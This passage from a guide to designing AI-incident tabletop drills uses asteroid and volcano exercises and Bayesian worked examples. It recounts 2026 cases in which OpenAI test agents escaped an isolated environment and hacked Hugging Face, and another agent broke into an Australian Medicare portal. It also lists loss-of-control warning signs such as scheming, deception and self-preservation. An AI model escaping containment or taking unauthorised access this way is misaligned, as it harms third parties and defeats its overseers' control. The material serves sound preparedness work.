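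On 5 February, with the estimate still rising, the planning group decided it was too early to recommend specific missions. It would reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view, or sooner if the threat grew. The possible impact was on 22 December 2032, so a three-month delay would use little of the time available, and most of the useful observations would be in by then. If it was still unclear in May whether the asteroid would hit, astronomers would have to wait until 2028 for another good look. The decision was reasonable because the wait had an end date and the group knew what it would learn in the meantime, not because of the asteroid's eventual miss.

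NASA did not publish a risk corridor for 2024 YR4, although the players in both exercises had received one. A risk corridor shows possible impact sites as a line on a map, but leaves out the much larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass harmlessly. At a probability of 1%, such a map could frighten people in a dozen countries about an impact that would almost certainly not happen.

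The response had one serious weakness. It missed some of the best evidence, which was available only at the start. Radar can measure an asteroid's position very precisely, but only while the asteroid is near. Goldstone, the only suitable radar still working, might have been able to detect this one until 29 December. The asteroid's official risk rating rose from zero on 29 and 30 December, so the radar team had no reason to look in time. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until 2 January, but its astronomers had not yet heard about the rating. According to Lance Benner, a radar specialist, the giant Arecibo radar would probably have ended the alarm early if it had not collapsed in 2020. The astronomers who study asteroids' physical properties received no automatic alert. In April 2025 NASA tested one for its own coordinators, but was still discussing whether to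 alert those astronomers too.

### Volcano drills and the event tree

An asteroid scenario starts clearly with the object's discovery, but a volcano may rumble for months and then go quiet, or erupt after a few days of warning. New Zealand built this uncertainty into Exercise Ruaumoko, which tested the country's response to an eruption beneath Auckland, its largest city. The designers kept the time and place of the eruption secret. More than 1,500 people from about 125 organisations took part, according to the official report, *Exercise Ruaumoko ’08* (2008).

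The scenario began in November 2007 with deep earthquakes that nobody in Auckland could feel. Earthquakes are rare there, and these were of a type usually caused by moving fluid, so scientists raised the volcanic alert level to 1. The earthquakes stopped after 48 hours. A week later, the scientists concluded that any rising magma had probably stalled 40 to 50 kilometres down. Their conclusion was sensible given the evidence, and it seemed correct for more than three months.

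Earthquakes resumed in early March 2008 and grew steadily shallower. An eruption became more likely, but at first the earthquakes were too scattered to tell where it would happen. By 12 March they had started to cluster in one part of the city, and officials began to draw evacuation maps. On the morning of 13 March the cluster narrowed to the area around Mangere Inlet, where the simulated volcano erupted at 1.50 pm the next day. If responders had waited to know the location before moving anyone, they would have had little more than a day to evacuate people.

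Scientists tracked the exercise with a Bayesian event tree, which splits one hard question into a chain of easier ones: whether the volcano is restless, whether magma is causing the unrest, and whether there will be an eruption. Further branches cover the location and type of eruption. Each branch has a probability that assumes the earlier answers were yes, and multiplying these along the chain gives the overall probability.

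Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrest is certain, that there is an 80% chance magma is the cause, and that magma would lead to an eruption half the time. The probability of an eruption is then 40%. If there is a 25% chance that an eruption would occur in a particular district, that district's risk is 10%. Shallower earthquakes might raise the chance that magma is the cause to 95% and the chance that magma leads to an eruption to 80%, which makes an eruption 76% likely. If the earthquakes also cluster under the district, the chance that an eruption would occur there might rise to 60%, which brings the district's risk to about 46%. The district's risk more than quadruples while the probability of an eruption less than doubles, because the likely location has also become clearer.

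The starting probabilities come from past eruptions, theory, similar volcanoes and expert judgement. Readings from monitoring instruments then adjust them. Scientists decide in advance what counts as abnormal for each type of reading, and they can count a reading as partly abnormal. For instance, if five earthquakes a day were normal and 25 clearly abnormal, 15 might count as halfway. That way, a single extra earthquake doesn't suddenly change the forecast.

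Italian scientists had tested the method in MESIMEX, a drill at Vesuvius from 19 to 23 October 2006. The drill simulated the volcano's reawakening from the first warnings to the eruption, and the forecasters did not know what would happen. They received monitoring data in daily bulletins, compared each measurement with its thresholds to judge how abnormal it was, and updated the probability of each possible state of the volcano.

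Auckland was a harder case because nobody has ever recorded the warning signs of an eruption there. Its volcanic field has produced at least 49 volcanic centres in 250,000 years, but the last eruption was about 600 years ago. Before the exercise began, the scientists therefore entered the field's history and the signals they expected into the tree. The tree's estimate of the eruption probability reached 90% before the simulated eruption, and it forecast the location well. On average, its probabilities were within a few percentage points of the advisory scientists' independent estimates.

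This agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that either the model or the experts would predict a real eruption. Volcanologists wrote the scenario, set up the tree and advised the responders, and they had probably learned much the same things about how volcanoes behave. If volcanologists are wrong about Auckland, the scenario, the tree and the advice could all be wrong in the same way. The exercise did show that a formal model can reproduce expert judgement quickly and consistently, with every assumption open to challenge.

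Good forecasts did not produce a well-coordinated response, either. The evaluators praised the delivery of scientific information but found that agencies lacked a shared action plan, did not fully understand how to declare an emergency, and had not agreed on the basic assumptions for a mass evacuation. The agencies were in regular contact but were not clear about who would do what, and by when. A drill that scored only the probability estimates would not have revealed these problems.

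### What carries over to AI incidents

The IAWN notice is a good template for an inject. Its first page gives the probability, the range of possible damage and the date of the next useful information. In an AI exercise, a similar notice might report a 20% chance that an agent is acting without instructions and add that its complete logs will be available at six o'clock. The players could then debate whether to wait until six. If the notice left out the time, they would have to guess whether waiting was worthwhile.

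Published thresholds would also suit AI incidents, as long as they trigger a modest first step. When the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 reached 1%, NASA and IAWN notified governments within about two days, without having to debate whether 1% was worrying enough. The planning group could still decide to wait. An AI company could agree in advance when to inform the government and leave the choice of response to the people on duty.

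Players in an AI exercise should also know how long each action takes. If moving a hospital's work off a suspect system takes four hours, and the system must be off by midnight, players must decide by 8 p.m. The facilitator can post that deadline at the start, something the US asteroid players lacked. Time to save evidence can also run out, because logs can be overwritten and shutting down a server may erase its memory. The chance to measure 2024 YR4 by radar similarly passed before anyone knew the asteroid mattered. Saving a copy of the evidence should therefore require far less suspicion than shutting down a service.

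Probability estimates for AI incidents will be less precise than those for asteroids. Three centres could calculate 2.3%, 2.8% and 3.1% because they used the same physics and most of the same data, but two security teams with the same logs might justifiably reach 10% and 60%. The volcano method is therefore a more realistic model for AI exercises. Before play, designers can write down the chain of questions and what each warning sign means, then ask experts who have not seen the designers' figures to make their own estimates. If the estimates differ widely, players should not lose marks for disagreeing with the designers.

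Asteroids and volcanoes also do not react to being studied. Engineers can calculate how a deflection mission will change an asteroid's path, but an intruder or a runaway AI agent that detects responders disconnecting one machine may delete the logs on another. The designers' probabilities for later turns would then depend on the players' earlier actions, and a fixed series of injects could quickly stop making sense.

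The warning times differ even more. The asteroid players had 13 to 17 years, and Auckland had about two weeks after the earthquakes resumed. Attackers who use stolen credentials eight minutes after the first infection leave no time for an update before the first decision. In an AI drill, the players may have to disconnect something in the first turn and spend the rest finding out whether they should have.

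## Writing the hidden truth and the sequence of evidence

Designers of an AI drill have no orbits to simulate, so they have to write down their own assumptions and do the arithmetic. They fix the hidden truth, list the rival explanations and give each one a prior. Then they write the injects, estimate how probable each inject is under each explanation, and compute the benchmark probabilities, which are the posteriors implied by these figures. Finally, they check that the resulting path teaches what they intended.

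The running example is a suspicious event at a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and storage. One evening, large amounts of customers' data start moving between its servers, and nobody at the company ordered it. The cause could be criminals, a state, AI agents acting without authorisation, or a fault. The figures are illustrative, but a designer could defend each of them to an expert.

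### Fixing the truth first

In the main version of the drill, an AI developer has been testing a group of agents on a closed system. The agents found a way out and are now collecting data from the cloud provider to help them finish a task. The developer's staff have not noticed.

The designers need more detail than this. A 2005 volume of the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, on exercises about preventing terrorism, calls for a timeline from the event that first motivates the attackers to the lessons they draw afterwards. It also calls for profiles of the attackers and a description of the local threat. For the AI drill, designers would record when the agents got out, which servers they reached in what order, what traces they left, and what the developer knows at each hour.

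Players never see most of the ground truth, but they will ask questions that nobody scripted, such as whether the first login used an employee's account. A facilitator who makes up an answer may contradict the forensic report due two turns later. The 2005 volume therefore has one controller check every unscripted inject against the ground truth. In a rolling-uncertainty drill, the same person should estimate how much the answer changes the probabilities, because even an offhand answer gives players evidence.

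US guidance is inconsistent about who may read the ground truth. The 2005 volume restricts it to controllers, evaluators and the red team, and an Oregon state template puts it in the *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, but the 2020 edition of the Homeland Security programme lists it as a document for all participants. A drill about uncertainty has to follow the stricter rule, because players who have read the ground truth don't need to estimate it.

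### Rival explanations and priors

The four explanations must not overlap, or the same case would count twice. For instance, a case where criminals direct AI agents belongs under criminals, and the third explanation covers only agents that nobody told to do this. The list should also include an innocent cause that looks like the dangerous ones, such as the fault in the cloud example. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) proposes such look-alikes as a check on a tabletop exercise about online influence campaigns. Some of his cases involve a financial panic or a spontaneous protest, which can spread as fast as a coordinated campaign. Scala has not yet run the exercise.

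The designers give criminals a prior of 50%, a state 30%, AI agents 5% and a fault 15%. A provider could base three of these on its own records of similar alerts. The 5% for AI agents has the weakest basis, and it strongly affects the result. If it were 1%, with the other three scaled up in proportion, the evidence below would raise the probability of the AI explanation to 43% by the end of the drill. With a prior of 10%, the same evidence would raise it to 89%.

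Players should therefore receive the priors, or the incident records behind them, before the first turn. Otherwise each player brings her own, and it is hard to tell from an unusual final estimate how she handled the evidence. The 2005 volume recommends something similar because players who start with the background knowledge analysts normally have don't need many injects in the first hours.

### Writing the injects and their likelihoods

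The players learn four things, one per turn:

- the activity is happening at machine speed, faster than a person could type;
- by the next morning, nobody has demanded a ransom;
- an AI developer denies that its agents are involved;
- a forensic comparison matches the traces to that developer's test system.

Exercise planners usually record each inject on a form. A Massachusetts state template, the *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, has boxes for the time, sender, recipient, expected action and expected outcome. It has no box for probabilities, so designers of a rolling-uncertainty drill should add one for each explanation. Each box should record how likely the inject would be if that explanation were true, such as the probability that nobody would have demanded a ransom by morning if criminals were responsible.

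The deadline in that question matters because a week of silence is much stronger evidence against criminals than an hour of silence. The designers put the chance of silence until the deadline at 0.2 if criminals are responsible, since they usually want money, and at 0.5 if a state is. For AI agents and for a fault, they choose 0.9 rather than 1 because a hoaxer might claim credit.

A developer with no connection to the event would almost always deny involvement, so the likelihood of a denial is 0.95 under the three explanations in which its agents were not responsible. If its agents were responsible, the developer might admit this, decline to comment, or deny it out of ignorance or dishonesty, so the designers put the chance of a denial at 0.4.

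Each likelihood also has to account for the earlier injects. If criminals who work at machine speed are mostly data thieves who never ask for a ransom, 0.2 is too low for the second inject, even if it is right for criminals in general.

A less obvious mistake is to include a test only when it will come back positive. If the forensic team compares the traces with the developer's system only in drills where the agents are guilty, regular players will learn to infer guilt as soon as a comparison is announced. Every version of the drill should include the comparison, and the team should report a negative result as readily as a match.

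An inject does not have to favor one explanation over another. Some supply information that becomes useful only later, according to *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026). The 2005 volume also lets planners agree on some "white noise", or superfluous information. A noise inject is equally likely under all four explanations, so the benchmark does not change, and a player who changes her estimate has reacted to irrelevant information.

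### Computing the benchmark

The easiest way to do the calculation is to imagine 100,000 such events and, with each new piece of evidence, remove those that don't fit. At the start, criminals are behind 50,000 of them. Activity at machine speed would appear in 20% of those, so 10,000 remain. The percentages show each explanation's share of the remaining events. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

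| | Criminals | A state | AI agents | A fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50,000 (50%) | 30,000 (30%) | 5,000 (5%) | 15,000 (15%) | 100,000 |
| Likelihood of machine speed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | |
| Events left | 10,000 (37%) | 12,000 (45%) | 4,000 (15%) | 750 (3%) | 26,750 |
| Likelihood of no ransom demand | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Events left | 2,000 (16%) | 6,000 (49%) | 3,600 (29%) | 675 (5%) | 12,275 |
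| Likelihood of the denial | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.95 | |
| Events left | 1,900 (20%) | 5,700 (59%) | 1,440 (15%) | 641 (7%) | 9,681 |
| Likelihood of the forensic match | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.02 | |
| Events left | 38 (2%) | 285 (17%) | 1,296 (79%) | 13 (1%) | 1,632 |

The AI explanation moves from 5% to 15%, 29%, 15% and finally 79%. A state is the leading explanation from the first inject until the last, although the AI explanation gets most of the attention in between.

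### Checking what the path teaches

The scenario includes the denial so that players have to lower their estimate at some point. Without it, the probability of the AI explanation would go from 5% to 15%, 29% and 90%, and players would practise only upward revisions. The denial has to count in the developer's favour, because an innocent company would be more likely to issue one than a guilty company. Somebody is likely to miss this and treat the denial as neutral or even suspicious, on the grounds that a guilty company would deny it anyway.

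The path should also expose common mistakes. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their priors when new information arrives. The first turn is a good test for this error because a player who ignored the priors completely and treated all four explanations as equally likely would put AI agents at 55% after the first inject, when the benchmark is 15%.

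People also tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. In the drill, the first two injects multiply the odds of the AI explanation by about 3.3 and 2.4, the denial divides them by 2.4, and the forensic match multiplies them by 22. If the pattern carries over, players will change their estimates too much in the first three turns and stop well short of 79% in the last. A drill with only weak injects would show only the overreaction.

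A late twist like the forensic match is suspect because it makes a good story. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, worked out how to reveal information over time to give a rational audience the most suspense or surprise. In a mystery novel built on their principles, twists become less likely but more dramatic as the book goes on, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015). A dramatic twist is therefore compatible with rational beliefs as long as it is rare, which it no longer is if an author puts one in every drill.

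### Why a rational estimate has no expected direction

After the denial, the AI explanation has a probability of 15%, and the players are waiting for the forensic result. The table shows what happens if there is a match. If there is no match, 8,049 of the 9,681 events remain, and AI agents are behind only 144 of them, or about 2%. At the third inject, there is therefore a 17% chance that the estimate will rise to 79% and an 83% chance that it will fall to 2%. The weighted average of these two outcomes is 15%, the same as the players' current estimate.

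The asteroid estimates obeyed the same rule, which follows from counting cases. For any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E, the cases in which H is true divide into those with the evidence and those without it:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the expected posterior, which is the average of the two possible posteriors weighted by their probabilities. Because the two sides are equal, a player who expects the next inject to raise her estimate on average should already have raised it.

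The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this rule with witch trials. If the accused woman fled, that counted as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed, the devil was said to have detained her. A player makes the same mistake if she would find both a denial and a refusal to comment suspicious. At least one of the developer's possible answers has to count in its favour.

The designers see the drill differently because they know the hidden truth. If AI agents are responsible, the forensic result will raise the estimate to 72% on average. If they are not, it will lower the estimate to 5% on average. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives a simple case with a prior of 50%, which rises to 60% on average if the hypothesis is true and falls to 40% if it is false. The two points of view are easy to confuse. A forum post, *What's BLUF?*, states that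 someone who gives an event a 60% chance will on average revise this towards 100%, but that is correct only in cases where the event happens. Designers who write only such cases will think a steady rise is natural, and their players will come to expect one.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The rule also provides a test of whether a person's changes of mind are reasonable. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, with the reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person with a well-founded prior, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A person who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain probably reads too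 much into the evidence, and one who becomes very confident with hardly any movement probably made up her mind too early.

The forensic result shows how this works:

| Result | Chance | AI explanation moves from 15% to | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 17% | 79% | 0.417 | −0.037 |
| No match | 83% | 2% | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| Weighted average | | 15% | 0.084 | 0.084 |

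The two columns differ greatly for each result and agree only on average. A match leaves the players slightly less certain than before, because 79% is closer to 50% than 15% is.

The test is useful for AI incidents because an evaluator can apply it to a player's estimates without settling the right likelihoods, such as whether a forensic match deserved 0.05 or 0.3. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who had estimated the chances of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so the test seems to measure a personal habit that training might address.

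A single drill provides far too little data, however. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. If a player starts each drill with AI agents at 5% and learns the truth at the end, the average movement per drill should be 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so she would need about 63 drills. Evaluators can collect data faster by adding up the movement for all four explanations, which together start with 13 times as much uncertainty as the AI-agent explanation alone. Pooling data from players in the same room helps less than it seems to, because they all see the same evidence. The test also misses mistakes that a player makes when her estimate is exactly 50%.

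The test can be more useful to designers, who can apply it to their own scripts. In the running example, if the drill ends by confirming that AI agents were responsible, the total movement is 0.51, nearly 11 times the expected amount. One such path is no cause for concern, since a rational player who starts at 5% could see that much movement in up to 9% of drills. But if every drill follows a path like this, the scripts would cause even perfectly rational players to fail the test.

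### How many drills should end in a false alarm

Suppose a team has played ten drills in which the probability that AI agents were responsible stood at 15% after the third inject, and they turned out to be responsible every time. A player who began with no view about how often this happens should now put the probability of it happening again at about 92%. Although she has reasoned correctly, the drills have misled her, and in a real incident she may treat a 15% chance as near certainty and publicly blame a company that did nothing. Scala warns that premature or exaggerated accusations damage an institution's credibility and make its later warnings less effective.

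If 15% is the right estimate after the third inject, AI agents should be responsible in about 15% of the drills that reach this point. Designers can write the first three injects once, then fork the scenario into versions with different forensic results and endings. Based on the table, a state would be responsible in 12 of 20 drills, criminals in four, AI agents in three and a fault in one. A few drills should also have a misleading forensic result, because about one match in five occurs when AI agents are not responsible.

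A false alarm about AI agents can still be useful practice for senior people, who have little time and want to prepare for the worst case, because it usually involves another real incident. Only one of the 20 endings is a mere fault. In 16 others, the company faces criminals or a hostile state, and its managers still have to protect customers, preserve evidence and decide whom to tell. Until the fourth inject, they also face the same decisions whatever the ending.

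The objection is stronger for a team that trains rarely. If endings are random, a team that plays four drills has a 53% chance of never seeing one in which AI agents are responsible. It would need 15 drills for a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Few executives will ever play 15, and an organisation could reasonably decide that they must rehearse the rare case at least once.

Designers could therefore show disasters more often than they would really happen and tell the players so. Suppose AI agents are responsible in half of the drills that reach the fork. A player who knows this should put the probability that AI agents are responsible at 50% after the third inject and 96% after a forensic match, while the right answers for a real incident are still 15% and 79%. The facilitator has to ask for the real-world figure, for example, "If this happened at work tomorrow, how likely is it that AI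 agents would be responsible?" Even then, several vivid endings may influence players' estimates more than one sentence in a briefing.

Random endings are better for security staff who train several times a year. The organisers can roll a 20-sided die before each session, which also keeps them from choosing dramatic endings too often. For executives who come once a year, organisers would do better to over-represent the disaster, tell them so, and spend ten minutes of the debrief on the ending they did not get. Seeing that either a state or a broken server could have been behind the same three injects helps the executives understand what 15% means.

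### When experts disagree about the likelihoods

All of this depends on likelihoods that nobody can look up. The designers should ask several experts to estimate them before any of the experts sees the others' answers. Concrete questions work best, such as "Out of 100 intrusions by a state that looked like this, in how many would the traces match this developer's test system?" The experts then compare their reasons and answer again. Often they will find that they understood the inject differently. For example, one may have taken "match" to mean identical code and another a similar style. A clearer inject will then bring their numbers closer together.

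Some disagreements will remain, and the designers should calculate which of them matter. Suppose one expert thinks that a developer whose agents had escaped would deny it 90% of the time, because it would not yet know. Raising the likelihood of a denial from 0.4 to 0.9 moves the final estimate for AI agents from 79% to 90%, so they remain the leading explanation. Another expert objects that states steal and copy tools, so the likelihood of a forensic match if a state was responsible should be 0.3, not 0.05. That change lowers the AI explanation to 42% and puts a state ahead at 56%. Evidence that an adversary plants on purpose raises further problems, which belong with the design of adversaries.

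The benchmark for the last turn is then a range from 42% to 79%. A single figure would overstate the precision, but this range is too wide to show whether a player weighed the match well. If the exercise is meant to train judgement, the designers should rewrite the inject until the range narrows.

If the purpose is to practise decisions, they can give the disagreement to the players. In the same turn, the provider's own forensic team writes that a state would produce such a match in 5% of cases, and an outside firm writes that it would do so in 30%. Players who trust both teams equally should average these two likelihoods, which gives 17.5% for a match under a state and a final estimate of 55%. They will be tempted to average the two conclusions instead, 79% and 42%, which gives 61%. The correct estimate is lower because the match is evidence for the outside firm's figure, which made a match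 more likely. A later inject could help settle the dispute, for example by revealing whether anyone outside the developer had access to its test system.

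## Starting the exercise before anyone knows there is an incident

In the running example, large amounts of data start moving in the first turn, so the players immediately know that something is wrong. RAND's "Day After" exercises also open with a briefing on a crisis. Starting this way is efficient, because the session is short and people have come to discuss a crisis. But it skips the decision that there is an incident at all, which is often the hardest one in a real case.

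People invited to an exercise on AI incidents already know to expect one. An engineer who has set aside an afternoon for it will take the first strange log entry as the start of the incident. On an ordinary workday, she might see the same entry among forty others and quickly close it. Two cases from 2026 show how long an incident can go unrecognised, even when people in the organisation already have some of the evidence.

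### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report on the incident:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
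| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After a server fails, responders discover that someone has taken administrator control of it, and they take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
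| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

On 27 June the responders correctly traced the alert to a test of hacking skills. This probably made the alert less worrying, because people expect such a test to produce strange traffic. Players in an exercise can likewise miss the incident even after they correctly trace an alert to its source.

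The discovery on 5 July was much stronger evidence, but OpenAI treated it mainly as a security flaw. Staff blocked the weak points, reported the flaw to the software's maker and restarted the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that agents were exchanging messages, or why this mattered. Yet one team had noticed the messages in May, and the responders had seen them again on 27 June.

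The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. Responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had some of the evidence, but they had not combined it when they were in contact three days earlier.

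Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review can't confirm what happened in May and June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which is believable because it doesn't flatter the company. Its claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in deserves more caution, since an attack is easier to catch after studying it.

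Hugging Face recognised the attack faster. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, and the attack had begun the previous Saturday. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company's software, which sorts routine security data, flagged the break-in by linking several signals. When Hugging Face went to law enforcement, it knew that AI agents were involved but not whose they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

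### The Medicare portal

An incident caused by another OpenAI agent in June took far longer to come to light. While researching medical spending, the agent hacked into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline. The dates below are Australian.

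| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, rate the impact "low" and take the portal offline | 88 |
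| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

*Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, from Tom's Hardware, reports the prime minister's count of 84 days between the agent gaining access and the email arriving. The count runs from 18 June, the US date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email's arrival. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days.

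OpenAI caused most of the delay. It found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, then waited another 29 days before reporting it. Its email went to a public inbox for security tips that attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day, so nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before the agency began checking whether the vulnerability was real.

The "low" rating was reasonable as a measure of damage. But the incident was believed to be the first known breach of a government system by AI agents acting on their own, which a damage scale doesn't measure. On 19 September, the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of cybersecurity replied that it had not, because the first priority had been to verify and fix the problem. An exercise can test for this with an incident that does little harm but that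 specialists elsewhere would urgently want to hear about.

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. Under one of them, officials would consider time limits for reporting such incidents, but there is no rule yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The deadline would depend on when the limit starts. A two-week limit that started with the access would have expired on 3 July, long before OpenAI knew about the incident. One that started with OpenAI's own record of the incident would have expired on 26 August at the latest, 15 days before the email.

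### Which warning signs an organisation could see

It would be easier to recognize an incident early if people agreed on what to look for. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose seven warning signs. They borrow their method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the steps an enemy would probably take before an attack. The last column of the table is inferred from what each party can normally observe.

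| Warning sign | What it might look like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals | Gaps in the model's written reasoning, invented justifications | The developer |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use | The developer, or a customer that runs its own tests |
| Manipulation | An AI system talks an employee into giving it more access | The employee, if she realises it |
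| Self-preservation | The system resists a shutdown or hides its errors | Whoever operates it |
| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission, attempts to copy data out | Any organisation with ordinary security monitoring |
| Competent pursuit of an unintended goal | The system meets its target by harmful means | The operator and its customers |
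| Drift in the model or its behaviour | Gradually less reliable answers, changes to the model that nobody logged | Mainly the developer |

Of these, the unauthorised acquisition of resources is the easiest for an outsider to observe, and it was visible in both 2026 incidents. It is also one of the least specific, though, because a human thief or a badly configured backup program can produce the same network connections. An AI system's written reasoning may give better clues to what it is doing, but usually only the developer can read all of it, and it may omit the system's real reasons. Injects for a bank's security team should therefore be network logs and customer complaints, while an AI developer's team can also receive extracts from the model's reasoning.

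The list has no settled scientific basis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection depends largely on the developers, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently in tests than in real use. The report also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers agree on how to escalate an incident and practise doing so regularly.

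Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also offer a severity scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated cases in real use, and level 3 includes repeated cases with a consistent pattern. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale mainly describes how far the risk has developed across the industry, so it is awkward to apply to a single event. The Hugging Face attack came out of a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it also did measurable harm to a real company, which suggests level 4.

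In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research grade individual events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They based these grades on 12 scenarios from 130 works. Both of the 2026 incidents look like deviations.

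Players can't assign such a grade in the first turn, because it depends on how the incident ends. But it is useful to ask about severity and difficulty in every turn, meaning how much harm there has been so far and how hard it would be to stop what is happening. A few unexplained file transfers may have done almost no harm, but nobody can say how to stop them until somebody knows the cause.

### Why most alarms are false

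Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition of loss of control, people will raise false alarms about events that fall short of it. False alarms are hard to avoid even with a good definition, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 reports of unusual events a year, and five of them are serious. A screening rule that flags 80% of the serious reports and 5% of the rest will flag four serious reports and about 50 harmless ones. Only 4 of the 54 flagged reports, or about 7%, are serious.

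An analyst who dismisses every flag will be right 93% of the time but will miss every serious incident. If she investigates every flag, she will have about one false alarm a week and may stop reading carefully after a few months.

A more selective rule would help a great deal. If it flagged only 1% of the harmless reports, there would be 14 flags a year, and 29% of them would be real. A second check would also help. Suppose the analyst examines the original 54 flagged reports with a method that is as accurate as the rule but relies on different information. She would pass on about three serious reports and two or three harmless ones, so more than half of the cases that reach her managers would be real. But the two checks together would miss almost two of the five serious incidents.

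The same arithmetic applies when judging the staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June. They may have seen dozens of similar alerts that came to nothing, even though this one stands out in hindsight. Whether they were careless depends on how many there were and how disruptive a pause would have been. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is sensible for an internal test, but a hospital couldn't switch off a system every week because of a 7% chance.

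### Staging an unclear onset

Designers can adapt the running example by starting it ten days before the large data transfers. The players are the cloud provider's duty staff, and the facilitator hands them the reports from a normal shift. A customer complains about slow storage, an employee logs in from Portugal, a backup takes three times as long as usual, and two servers exchange a small file that nobody scheduled. The players can close a report, keep watching, investigate or declare an incident. Each investigation takes two analyst-hours, and the team has six per turn. Without a limit, players would investigate everything, and the exercise would not show which reports they find suspicious.

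Most of the reports should be false alarms with an innocent explanation that the players can discover. The employee in Portugal, for example, is on holiday and wanted to check her email. The organisation's own closed reports are a good source of false alarms, because invented ones are often too obviously harmless or sinister. A true report can be hidden among them, such as an email, modelled on the Medicare case, that an unfamiliar AI company sends to a public inbox at 2.42 am and that sits between a hoax and a request for a reward.

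A session cannot fit 200 reports for every serious incident, so designers can assume that the screening rule has already been applied and give participants only the flagged reports. About one flagged report in 13 is real, so 13 is a realistic number for one session.

Starting the exercise earlier also changes the priors. The running example gave AI agents a 5% chance of being the cause if the event was real. If a flagged report has a 7% chance of being real, multiplying the two probabilities, as in the volcanologists' event tree, gives about a 0.4% chance that the report is real and AI agents are behind it.

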